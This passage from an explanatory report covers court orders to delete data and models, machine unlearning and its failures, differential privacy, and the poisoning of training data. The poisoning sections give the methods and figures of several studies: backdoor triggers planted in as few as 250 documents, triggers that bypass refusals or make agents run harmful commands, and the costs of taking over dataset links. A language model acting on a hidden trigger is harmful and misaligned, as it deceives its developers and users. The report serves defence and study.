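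The lack of medical knowledge did not cause the same trouble in Rathi and Radford's experiment. After they removed medical tokens, they could still train the model to refuse medical questions, and it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model. A developer can therefore combine filtering with training a model to refuse. But it has to choose which subjects to filter out before training begins. If it later finds that it left one out, repeating the training can take months and cost millions of dollars.

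## Deleting data that a model has already learned from

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever from 2015 until September 2020. It told some users who closed their accounts that it would permanently delete their photos. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that until at least October 2019 the company had not deleted the photos of any user who closed an account. It also alleged that Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete the photos and the face recognition models.

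### The Everalbum order

In February 2017, Everalbum added a feature that grouped a user's pictures by the faces in them. It was on by default, and most users could not turn it off until April 2019. According to the FTC, the company extracted millions of images of faces from users' photos between September 2017 and August 2019 and combined them with public datasets to train its own face recognition technology. It did not share the photos themselves with its business customers. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

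The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set a separate deadline for each kind of data:

- **Photos and videos** of users who had asked to close their accounts: 30 days.
- **Face embeddings**, the strings of numbers that software calculates to describe a face, unless the user had expressly agreed to them: 90 days.
- **Models and algorithms** developed "in whole or in part" with Ever users' biometric information, which included their photos: 90 days.

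The rule on models was much broader than the rule on photos. It covered models trained on any Ever user's pictures, including those of people who still had an account. The FTC did not have to show that a model could reproduce anybody's face, only that the company had trained it on those pictures. This made the rule easy to apply but blunt, since the company would have had to destroy a whole model even if only one training photo in a thousand had come from Ever.

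Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement, and the FTC could demand records and interview staff. The deletion clause did not expressly require the company to recall copies of its models from business customers. It also let the company keep anything that another law or a court required it to keep, including evidence in a lawsuit, until 30 days after that obligation ended. A court could therefore have delayed the destruction of a model, much as the New York court delayed the deletion of ChatGPT conversations.

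The order became final in May 2021. The company, which had already closed the app, stayed in business and changed its name to Paravision. In its first compliance report, Paravision said it had confirmed all three deletions to the FTC on time. It also said that the face recognition it now sold had not been trained on any data from Ever, only on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers who had to obtain consent.

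The FTC has advised businesses that a company breaks a promise to delete data if it cuts off the customer's access but keeps the data on its own systems.

### Later orders to delete models

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer give up illegal profits. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users.

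In March 2022, a court approved a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. They had marketed a weight loss app to children as young as eight and, according to the FTC, collected their data without parental consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The requirement to destroy algorithms seems to have been a precaution, as there may not have been any. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) pointed out that the government had never alleged that Kurbo trained a model on the children's data.

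The FTC alleged that when Alexa users deleted their voice recordings, Amazon kept written transcripts in a form it could use for product development. In a 2023 settlement, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop using voice, location and children's data to create or improve products after a customer had asked for deletion. In its summary, the FTC mentions no duty to delete models that Amazon had already trained.

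The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid's December 2023 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The Everalbum clause had not mentioned copies held outside the company.

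South Korea's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), used the same remedy in January 2025. The payment service Kakao Pay had sent its users' data to Alipay without their consent, and Alipay had built a model to estimate whether a customer had enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. The PIPC (2025) fined Kakao Pay and Apple and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

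The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people regarded deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that all options remained open, but that the remedy had to solve the problem. On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion.

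In 2014, OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai, against OkCupid's privacy policy. Clarifai later deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. By then it had held the photos for more than eleven years, and it did not say how long the models had been in use.

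### Why deleting a file leaves the model unchanged

Suppose a clinic stores the average age of five patients, who are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 years old. The average is 50. If the oldest patient asks the clinic to erase her data and it deletes her file, the stored average still reflects her age. The clinic can easily correct it by multiplying 50 by five, subtracting 70 and dividing by four. This gives 45, exactly the average it would have calculated if she had never been a patient.

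A neural network combines information from all its training examples, and nobody can subtract one example's contribution afterwards. During training, software compares the model's prediction with the example and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each change depends on the weights left by the previous one, so if one early example had been left out, every later step would have come out a little differently. The finished model runs without the training files, so deleting them has no effect on its answers.

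One training example usually has a tiny effect on a model, but sometimes a model memorises a text well enough to reproduce it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and asked it to continue the text word for word. They repeatedly asked for more and obtained 76.8% of the book almost verbatim, counting only long unbroken passages. Deleting every copy of the novel from Google's training files after training would not have prevented this, because the model was answering from its weights.

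That figure was unusually high. The researchers tested models from four companies on eleven books still in copyright, and most of the experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated, and passages from a famous novel appear on thousands of web pages. A CV that appears once is much less likely to be memorised, but its owner has no practical way to find out whether it was.

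Extracting a text from a model can prove that the model has memorised it, but a failed attempt does not prove that it hasn't, because a different prompt might have worked. This makes it difficult for a company to show that its model contains no personal data.

### The European test for an anonymous model

The GDPR's right to erasure applies to personal data, so it covers a trained model only if the model contains such data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data, because they break text into fragments and keep only statistical relations between them. On that view, a person could ask a company to erase her data from its files and outputs, but would have no right to have it erased from the model.

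The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national authorities agree on a common interpretation, did not accept this as a general rule. Its *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority, requires a case-by-case assessment. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

1. someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
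2. someone obtains such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

The EDPB requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" but gives no number. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger evidence than one that a few employees use internally, because strangers can examine its weights and train it further. The developer must document its case, including how well the model resisted known attacks. If it can't, the authority may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

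Leyla, the applicant in Hamburg, would probably have little success challenging the model that ranked her. It produces only a score, from which it would be hard to recover any one of the 400,000 applications. If the supplier had instead trained a CV-drafting chatbot on the applications, and it sometimes produced a real applicant's address, the chatbot would fail the second part of the test.

The consequences can be as severe as in the Everalbum case. The EDPB notes that an authority may order a company to erase unlawfully processed data from its training set. If that is impossible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. But if the company makes the model truly anonymous before using it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier violation should not affect the lawfulness of that use. Developers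 therefore have a strong reason to look for ways to remove data from a model without destroying it.

### A definition of machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. The obvious method is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers use this as the standard for judging other unlearning methods.

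They can't simply check whether two models have the same weights. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so even two runs on identical data produce different weights. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the full dataset and *F* the part to forget. Let *U* be the unlearning procedure, which receives the trained model, the dataset and the list of items to remove. Then for every set *S* of possible models:

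P[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*A*(*D* without *F*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition of this kind. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce any given model with the same probability, so the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the probabilities differ by a factor of at most about 1.105. A small δ allows for rare exceptions.

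The formula describes a procedure, so the weights of one finished model can't prove that a company followed it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training on different datasets can lead to the same weights. To check that a company removed somebody's data, an auditor would therefore need records of how the company did it. A regulator that accepts a sworn statement, as the FTC did, would need the same records if it later doubted the statement.

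### SISA training

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to make retraining cheaper by preparing for deletions in advance. The method's name, SISA, stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. **Sharding.** The developer divides the training data into separate parts, or shards, so that each example is in only one of them.
2. **Isolation.** It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no information, so an example can affect only one of them.
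3. **Slicing.** It divides each shard further into slices. Training begins with the first slice, continues with the first and second together, and so on, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice.
4. **Aggregation.** When the system is in use, every model gives an answer and software combines them, for example by majority vote.

To delete an example, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the last checkpoint saved before the model was trained on that slice, removes the example and retrains the model from there. The other models don't change. This is exact unlearning, because the affected model has been trained only on the remaining data.

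### An example with 20 shards

A photo service that trains a classifier on a million pictures could divide them into 20 shards of 50,000 and train a separate model on each. If a user asks the service to delete one picture, it retrains only the model whose shard contained that picture. If training on all the data takes 100 hours, this retraining takes five.

Slices reduce the retraining time a little further. Suppose each shard has ten slices. The first stage of training uses one slice, the second uses two and the last uses all ten. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, training takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of about five and a half minutes each. If the picture is in slice 4, the service repeats stages 4 to 10, which takes 49 units, or just under four and a half hours. Removing a picture in slice 10 takes only 55 minutes. The average over all ten slices is three and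 a half hours.

This works much less well when many people ask for deletion, because their pictures are scattered. If *k* pictures are spread at random, they affect 20 × (1 − 0.95^*k*) shards on average. Leaving slices aside, the costs are:

| Pictures to delete | Shards affected, on average | Hours if the service handles them together | Hours if it handles them one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
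| 5 | 4.5 | 23 | 25 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64 | 100 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92 | 250 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99 | 500 |

Deleting 100 pictures, or one in 10,000, takes almost as much computation as retraining everything. The service can avoid a lot of retraining by processing requests together once a month, which fits the month that the GDPR normally allows for a response. It can also keep each user's pictures in one shard. Deleting a user's 20 pictures then takes five hours of retraining instead of about 64. Bourtoule and colleagues suggested going further by grouping the data of people who are likely to request deletion, if the developer can predict who they are.

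In experiments, SISA made unlearning 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. On ImageNet, a much harder image recognition task, it was 1.36 times as fast. Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, so accuracy tends to fall as the number of shards rises, especially on difficult tasks.

SISA is a poor fit for large language models. A developer would have to run 20 models to answer one question, and each would have learned less than a single model trained on all the data. The same phone number may also appear on web pages in twelve shards, and the developer would have to find every copy.

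A less obvious drawback of the method is how much data it requires a company to keep. The service in the example has to keep its training pictures for as long as it uses the model, because it can't retrain without them. It also needs an index of which user's pictures went into which slice, and up to 200 checkpoints. When it deletes a picture, it must also delete every checkpoint made after the model saw that picture, or a version of the model trained on it will still exist. A company that follows the principle of storage limitation and deletes its training set early loses the ability to unlearn exactly.

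### Approximate unlearning in language models

Retraining a large language model for each deletion request is impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to adjust the existing weights instead. These methods lack the guarantee in the formal definition, but are meant to produce a similar result with a small fraction of the computation.

The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training changes the weights to make the training text more probable, and gradient ascent changes them to make the unwanted text less probable. If it continues for too long, the model begins to produce nonsense on every subject. Developers therefore usually combine it with ordinary training on text that the model should still know, and minimise

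−(error on the text to forget) + λ × (error on the text to keep)

where λ determines how strongly they protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, changed the first term so that its effect weakens as the unwanted text becomes improbable, which makes this collapse much slower.

Another approach trains the model on replacement text. For *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) rewrote passages from the novels with generic names and trained Meta's Llama 2 on the generic continuations. After about one hour of computing on a single chip, the model no longer seemed familiar with the books. Other methods act on the calculations inside the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) presented one called RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It disrupts the internal signals that hazardous text produces and tries to leave the signals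 for harmless text unchanged.

To test unlearning methods properly, researchers need a comparison model that was never trained on the data to be removed. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this practical in *TOFU* by inventing 200 fictional authors and creating 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a model on all of them, used unlearning methods to remove some of the authors, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others. None of the methods tested came close enough to the comparison model to count as effective.

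*MUSE*, by Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most could stop the model from reciting the text, but only one avoided serious leaks about which texts had been in the training data. Removing too much can cause such a leak. A model that has never seen an article assigns it a moderately low probability. If unlearning has made that probability extremely low, an attacker can tell that the article was removed. This could leave a person who wanted nobody to know that her medical story was in the data worse off than if it had been left there.

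### How removed knowledge returns

A more demanding test is to train the model a little further and see whether the knowledge returns. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models treated with RMU on just ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities. Those examples could not have taught the models biology, so the models must still have had the knowledge.

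In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied unlearning to a set of facts that could not be deduced from each other, such as people's birthdays. They then retaught the model some of the facts and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had removed the other facts, the model could only have guessed them, but it regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning.

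Unlearned knowledge can return even without further training. Developers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general ability. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. This is probably because these methods change each weight very little, so rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values may round to 0.5.

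These findings are a serious problem for a model that anyone can download. They matter less for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because customers can't round its weights or train it freely. They are also relevant to the European test, because quantisation is routine and it would be hard to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to use it.

More durable removal is possible but takes more computing. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first suppressed the unwanted knowledge, then damaged a copy of the model with random noise and trained it to imitate the suppressed model's answers. The copy learned only what the suppressed model still expressed. It resisted retraining about as well as a model trained from scratch without the data, but the process used 60% to 80% of the computing that full retraining would have needed. That saves too little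 to justify it for a single erasure request, though a developer might consider doing it once to remove a large body of illegal data.

### Whether unlearning gives the law what it expects

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is a more basic problem than weak methods, which is that lawmakers tend to treat two different aims as one. Removal means that certain data no longer influence the weights, while suppression means that the model does not produce certain content, and neither guarantees the other.

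A filter that stops a model from giving out a woman's address suppresses the address but may leave it in the weights. Retraining the model without the page that listed her address removes what it learned from that page, but it might still work out the address from other pages that mention her street and her employer.

Deletion is harder when the request concerns an idea instead of a file. A developer can find and delete a particular photo of a film character, but the character also appears in reviews, costumes, drawings and jokes, so no list of files covers everything the model has learned about it. Like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, a model that has unlearned a text can still use it if a user pastes it into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be one tool among several, and that lawmakers shouldn't expect it to solve the problem by itself.

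One reply is that the law seldom requires perfection. The EDPB asks that the likelihood of obtaining personal data from a model be insignificant, which a developer might achieve by combining imperfect removal with output filters and limits on access to the weights. Its opinion also says that techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training can reduce the impact on people's rights, and so help a company justify using their data. This gives approximate unlearning some legal value without treating it as erasure.

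The objection is also weaker when the complaint is about how a company obtained the data. Everalbum's users had a grievance even if no model could reproduce their faces, and destroying the models fully resolved it. Exact retraining would also have resolved it, but suppression would not, because the company would still have profited from a model built on their pictures.

Cooper and colleagues are most convincing about ordinary erasure requests to the makers of large language models. A person who asks a company to delete her data probably wants the model to stop saying things about her and wants nobody to be able to extract her data from it. A filter can often stop the model from saying things about her within days. Ensuring that nobody can extract her data would require either retraining the model or evidence that the data never left a recoverable trace. A company that has only a filter should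 not tell her that it has deleted her data from the model.

### Differential privacy as prevention

The alternative is to limit what a model can learn from any single example in the first place. Filtering leaves chosen subjects out of the training data. Differential privacy limits what the model can learn from every example equally, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance which ones are sensitive.

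The definition resembles the one for unlearning, and is older. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ. Smaller values mean more privacy. In the usual method, the developer changes each training step in two ways:

1. It calculates separately how each example would change the weights, and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit. An unusual example, such as a page with a rare name and a phone number, can then have no more influence than the limit allows.
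2. It adds the changes together and mixes in random noise, large enough to hide whether any one example was present.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters trained from scratch in this way. Its stated guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. This means an outcome can be at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely with a given sequence in the training data as without it.

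Suppose a phone number appears in only one training sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would produce the number in answer to a certain prompt once in a billion attempts. VaultGemma could then produce it at most about 7.5 times in a billion. Google also gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of training texts, checked whether it continued them correctly, and detected no memorisation.

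The guarantee protects individual sequences, though, and a person may appear in many of them. If the same phone number were in five sequences, their combined ε would be 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. The limit in the example would rise from 7.5 in a billion to roughly one in 45,000. This is a worst case, and the real risk is probably much smaller, but the formal protection is weak for anyone whose details are on hundreds of web pages. Google acknowledged that the model can learn facts that many sequences contain, which it must do to learn anything.

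The privacy protection also made the model less capable. Google likened VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The noise hides rare useful facts as well as rare personal details. A developer can offset the noise only by processing far more examples in each step, which takes more computing.

If a user asked Google to remove one sequence from VaultGemma, the company could argue that the model already behaves almost as if that sequence had never been in the training data. The model meets the unlearning definition with ε = 2 without any changes. This value corresponds to a factor of about 7.4 between probabilities with and without the sequence, and whether that is close enough is a legal question. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the measures authorities should consider when deciding whether a model is anonymous, but it sets no value for ε.

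## Protecting stored training data from tampering

To be able to retrain a model after a deletion request, a company has to keep its training data, which someone could alter in storage. Security researchers use the term "data poisoning" for planting or altering training data to change how a model behaves, and much of their work concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wanted. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model can pass them.

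### The experiment with 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of a model's training data to poison it. Large models would then be hard to poison, because they learn from far more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

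The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The largest model learned from 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents among the ordinary ones to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Gibberish does little harm, and they could measure it without further training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

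To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the results. Text was visibly worse when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model.

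For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At 0.1%, the share used in an earlier experiment, an attacker would have needed about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

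The study's largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

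In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour and included the later training. They planted text in 0.1% of the data, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, and then trained them further on clean data to become agents that run commands on a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent produced a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest.

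However, 0.1% of the data was about half a million documents. In a single run where the researchers planted only 2,500 and used the less effective trigger, the largest agent's success rate was 1.4%, down from 20%. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, but had a much weaker effect. A small, fixed number of documents may therefore be enough only for simple behaviours.

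### Links whose content changes

Some public training sets, including LAION-5B, are lists of links to pictures, with captions. The maintainer looks at each picture once, when compiling the list, but other people download the pictures months or years later. By then a website may have changed its pictures or passed to a new owner, who can put anything at the old address. The list still has the original caption, so a model would learn to connect the new picture with a description of the old one.

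In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined ten popular datasets of this kind and found that older lists were generally more exposed. In a 2010 list of celebrity faces, 6.5% of the pictures were on web domains whose registration had lapsed, compared with 0.3% in the English part of LAION-5B, from 2022. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of its domains had already lapsed by the day of its release.

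Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset, for $60. In a test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 of its pictures, a much smaller share, and the resulting model misclassified their target image in 60% of cases.

A developer can avoid changed links by downloading the files once and keeping them. Many dataset publishers don't offer such copies because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. A developer that does keep its own copy has to protect it from tampering.

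### Defences for stored data

Much of the official advice on protecting stored training data from tampering is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommended the guidance to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

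**Cryptographic hashes**, the exact hashes that LAION used to find known abuse images, can also show whether a file has changed. The agencies recommend that publishers attach a hash to every item and that downloaders discard any item whose hash no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began to include hashes of the images.

Checking pictures against their original hashes can remove a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a dataset with 3.3 million pictures, and in 2023 they downloaded the pictures again from the same links. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, so most of the other 1.8 million were probably harmless, but a strict check would have discarded them all. A perceptual hash check would accept a resized picture,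 but an attacker can design a false picture with a matching hash.

**Digital signatures** protect the hashes. An intruder who can alter a file may also be able to replace its stored hash with one that matches the altered file. To guard against this, the owner signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can create a valid signature. Software companies sign program code for the same reason. The agencies recommend signing the original data, and that anyone who later changes it sign the new version. Someone who steals the private key can sign false data, so the owner should store the key separately from the data.

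**Provenance records** show where each item came from and what has happened to it since. The agencies recommend a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. If an engineer crops a picture, the cropped version gets its own entry. A permanent ledger could make it impossible to comply with an erasure request, and the agencies accept that a company may need to delete old material. One solution is to put only the source, date and hash in the ledger and keep the pictures in ordinary storage.

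**Access control** limits who can read or change the data. Most people who train models need only read access. If one engineer can edit the data, the list of hashes and the ledger, the other checks offer little protection against that engineer or anyone who steals the engineer's password.

**Encryption** mainly keeps data secret. Someone who steals an encrypted disk can't read it without the key, and some forms of encryption also reveal whether anyone has altered the contents. But an intruder who logs in as an authorised editor can read and change the decrypted data.

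**Checking the data again before each training run** makes the other measures useful. The agencies advise developers to verify the database's certificate whenever they open it for training and, if the check fails, to stop and examine the whole database for changes. They also advise repeating data cleaning and filtering before any process that alters a model's weights, including fine-tuning. A developer that finds an altered file before training only has to restore the file, but after training it may have to replace the model.

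### A change that a hash reveals

In this invented example, the supplier of the hospital's X-ray system has 200,000 images and a file of labels that records what a doctor saw in each one. On 3 March 2025, the supplier calculates the label file's hash, a code that begins with 7c1e, and signs it. In June 2026, an intruder changes 300 labels from "collapsed lung" to "normal". When the supplier prepares a new version of the model in November, it calculates the hash again and gets a code that begins with b940. Because the two codes differ, the supplier stops before training begins.

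The hash shows only that the file has changed. To find the 300 labels, the supplier has to compare the file with a backup from before June. To find out whose account the intruder used, it needs the access log from June, which it would no longer have if it deleted logs after 90 days. Without the backup or the log, the supplier would know that it couldn't trust the file but not how to repair it.

### A file that was bad from the start

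Suppose instead that nobody broke in, but the supplier bought 5,000 of its X-rays from another company in February 2025, after someone there had changed 300 labels. The supplier calculated its hash in March from the altered file, so in November the hash matches and the signature is valid. The supplier can use them to confirm that this is the file it stored, but not that the labels were right.

A doctor could find the problem by rereading some of the images. If she picks 50 at random from all 200,000, she has only a 7% chance of seeing any of the false labels. If she picks 50 from the 5,000 that the supplier bought, which the provenance record identifies, the chance is about 95%. Once she has found a few errors, the supplier can use the same record to remove all 5,000 images.

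The agencies point out that web data collected by automated crawling have no checked original from which to calculate a hash. Volunteers constantly correct Wikipedia, but the copies it publishes periodically can preserve vandalism that an editor removed minutes later. Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each copy back for a day and adding the corrections made in that time. They estimated that this would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

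### How serious poisoning is in practice

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks and found none. In one dataset, a single website had changed both its owner and its pictures, but the new owner was a domain-name dealer showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million pictures had changed since the dataset's release, but none of the few thousand websites the researchers examined appeared malicious. This search is now several years old and covered only public picture datasets. Outsiders cannot search the leading companies' private training sets.

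Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to act first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model. It thinks an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any documents into a particular company's training set, rather than the number of documents needed. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers thought their gibberish test was unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models.

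*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard it is to get text into a training set. The researchers simulated planting text in public comments on web pages, without posting anything on real sites. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments. Some 72% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the usual quality filters. Together, these figures imply that planted text would get through on about 0.13% of all crawled pages. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which the researchers consider feasible with automation. Advertisements did not work, because their text does not appear in the saved pages.

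Graf and colleagues also found that the effect can fade. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival. At the highest dose, this shifted the preferences of a raw 1.3-billion-parameter model by 19 percentage points, but less than 3 points remained after ordinary training as an assistant. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. Their backdoors survived later training and were stronger in larger models. The results may differ because the two teams planted different things. A preference for one company can affect many ordinary answers, so later training has many chances to change it. A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, and clean training data do not contain the trigger. Neither team tested a model with more than 4 billion parameters.

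In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on poisoned data and found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster. An attacker who only wants to make a model worse at everything has a harder task. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the general loss of quality depends on the share of bad text, so a few hundred documents among billions would do very little.

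Some widely reported cases of poisoning do not involve training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quoted a writer who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours, much too fast for a new training run, so they had almost certainly found the page through a web search. Hashes and signatures on stored training data would not have prevented this.

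On this evidence, developers have most reason to protect their fine-tuning data. These datasets are small, so a modest number of bad examples can affect the model, and developers usually have the original files, so they can sign and check them. Defences are weaker for web text, and it is unclear whether a few hundred planted documents could make the largest models do anything worse than produce gibberish.

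### Finding the cause of a fault

The agencies advise operators to watch how a model's performance changes. A slow decline usually means the world has changed since training, while a sudden one is more likely to come from an attack. Monitoring performance does not reveal a backdoor, which causes no decline. On general tests, the largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored 58.5% on average, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

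If someone notices strange behaviour, the developer can look for the cause in the old training data by searching for the phrase that triggered the behaviour, comparing the files with earlier copies, or retraining a small model without the suspect source to see whether the fault disappears. Carlini and colleagues could check one dataset against its original files. Nobody had saved the original pictures in LAION-400M, so they could only compare numerical descriptions of those images.

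The investigators may also need the harmless part of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an outdated bird name. When they asked the model general questions as Michael, it answered like someone from the 19th century about 8% of the time. They repeated the experiment with 20,000 additional examples in which users with other names received modern bird names. The rate rose to 72% for Michael and stayed low for other names. The researchers think the model learned from the additional examples that the answer depended on the user's name.

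A developer that had kept only the 600 suspicious examples and retrained a model on them would have concluded that the examples had almost no effect. The result also casts doubt on a recommendation from the NSA and its partners to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. In this experiment, adding clean data of the same kind made the effect about nine times as strong.

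## Keeping deployed systems secure against compromise

An attacker who wants a company's secrets or money can break in through the software around its AI models, without touching the models or their training data. In March 2026, attackers added malicious code to LiteLLM, a package that many companies use to connect their programs to language models. In October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, reaching its wallets with help from one of the exchange's own AI tools.

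### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM lets developers send requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers without writing separate code for each one. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports 95 million downloads in one month. Most developers get LiteLLM from PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM is an attractive target for attackers because the machines that run it usually hold keys to paid AI services, and often to databases and cloud accounts as well.

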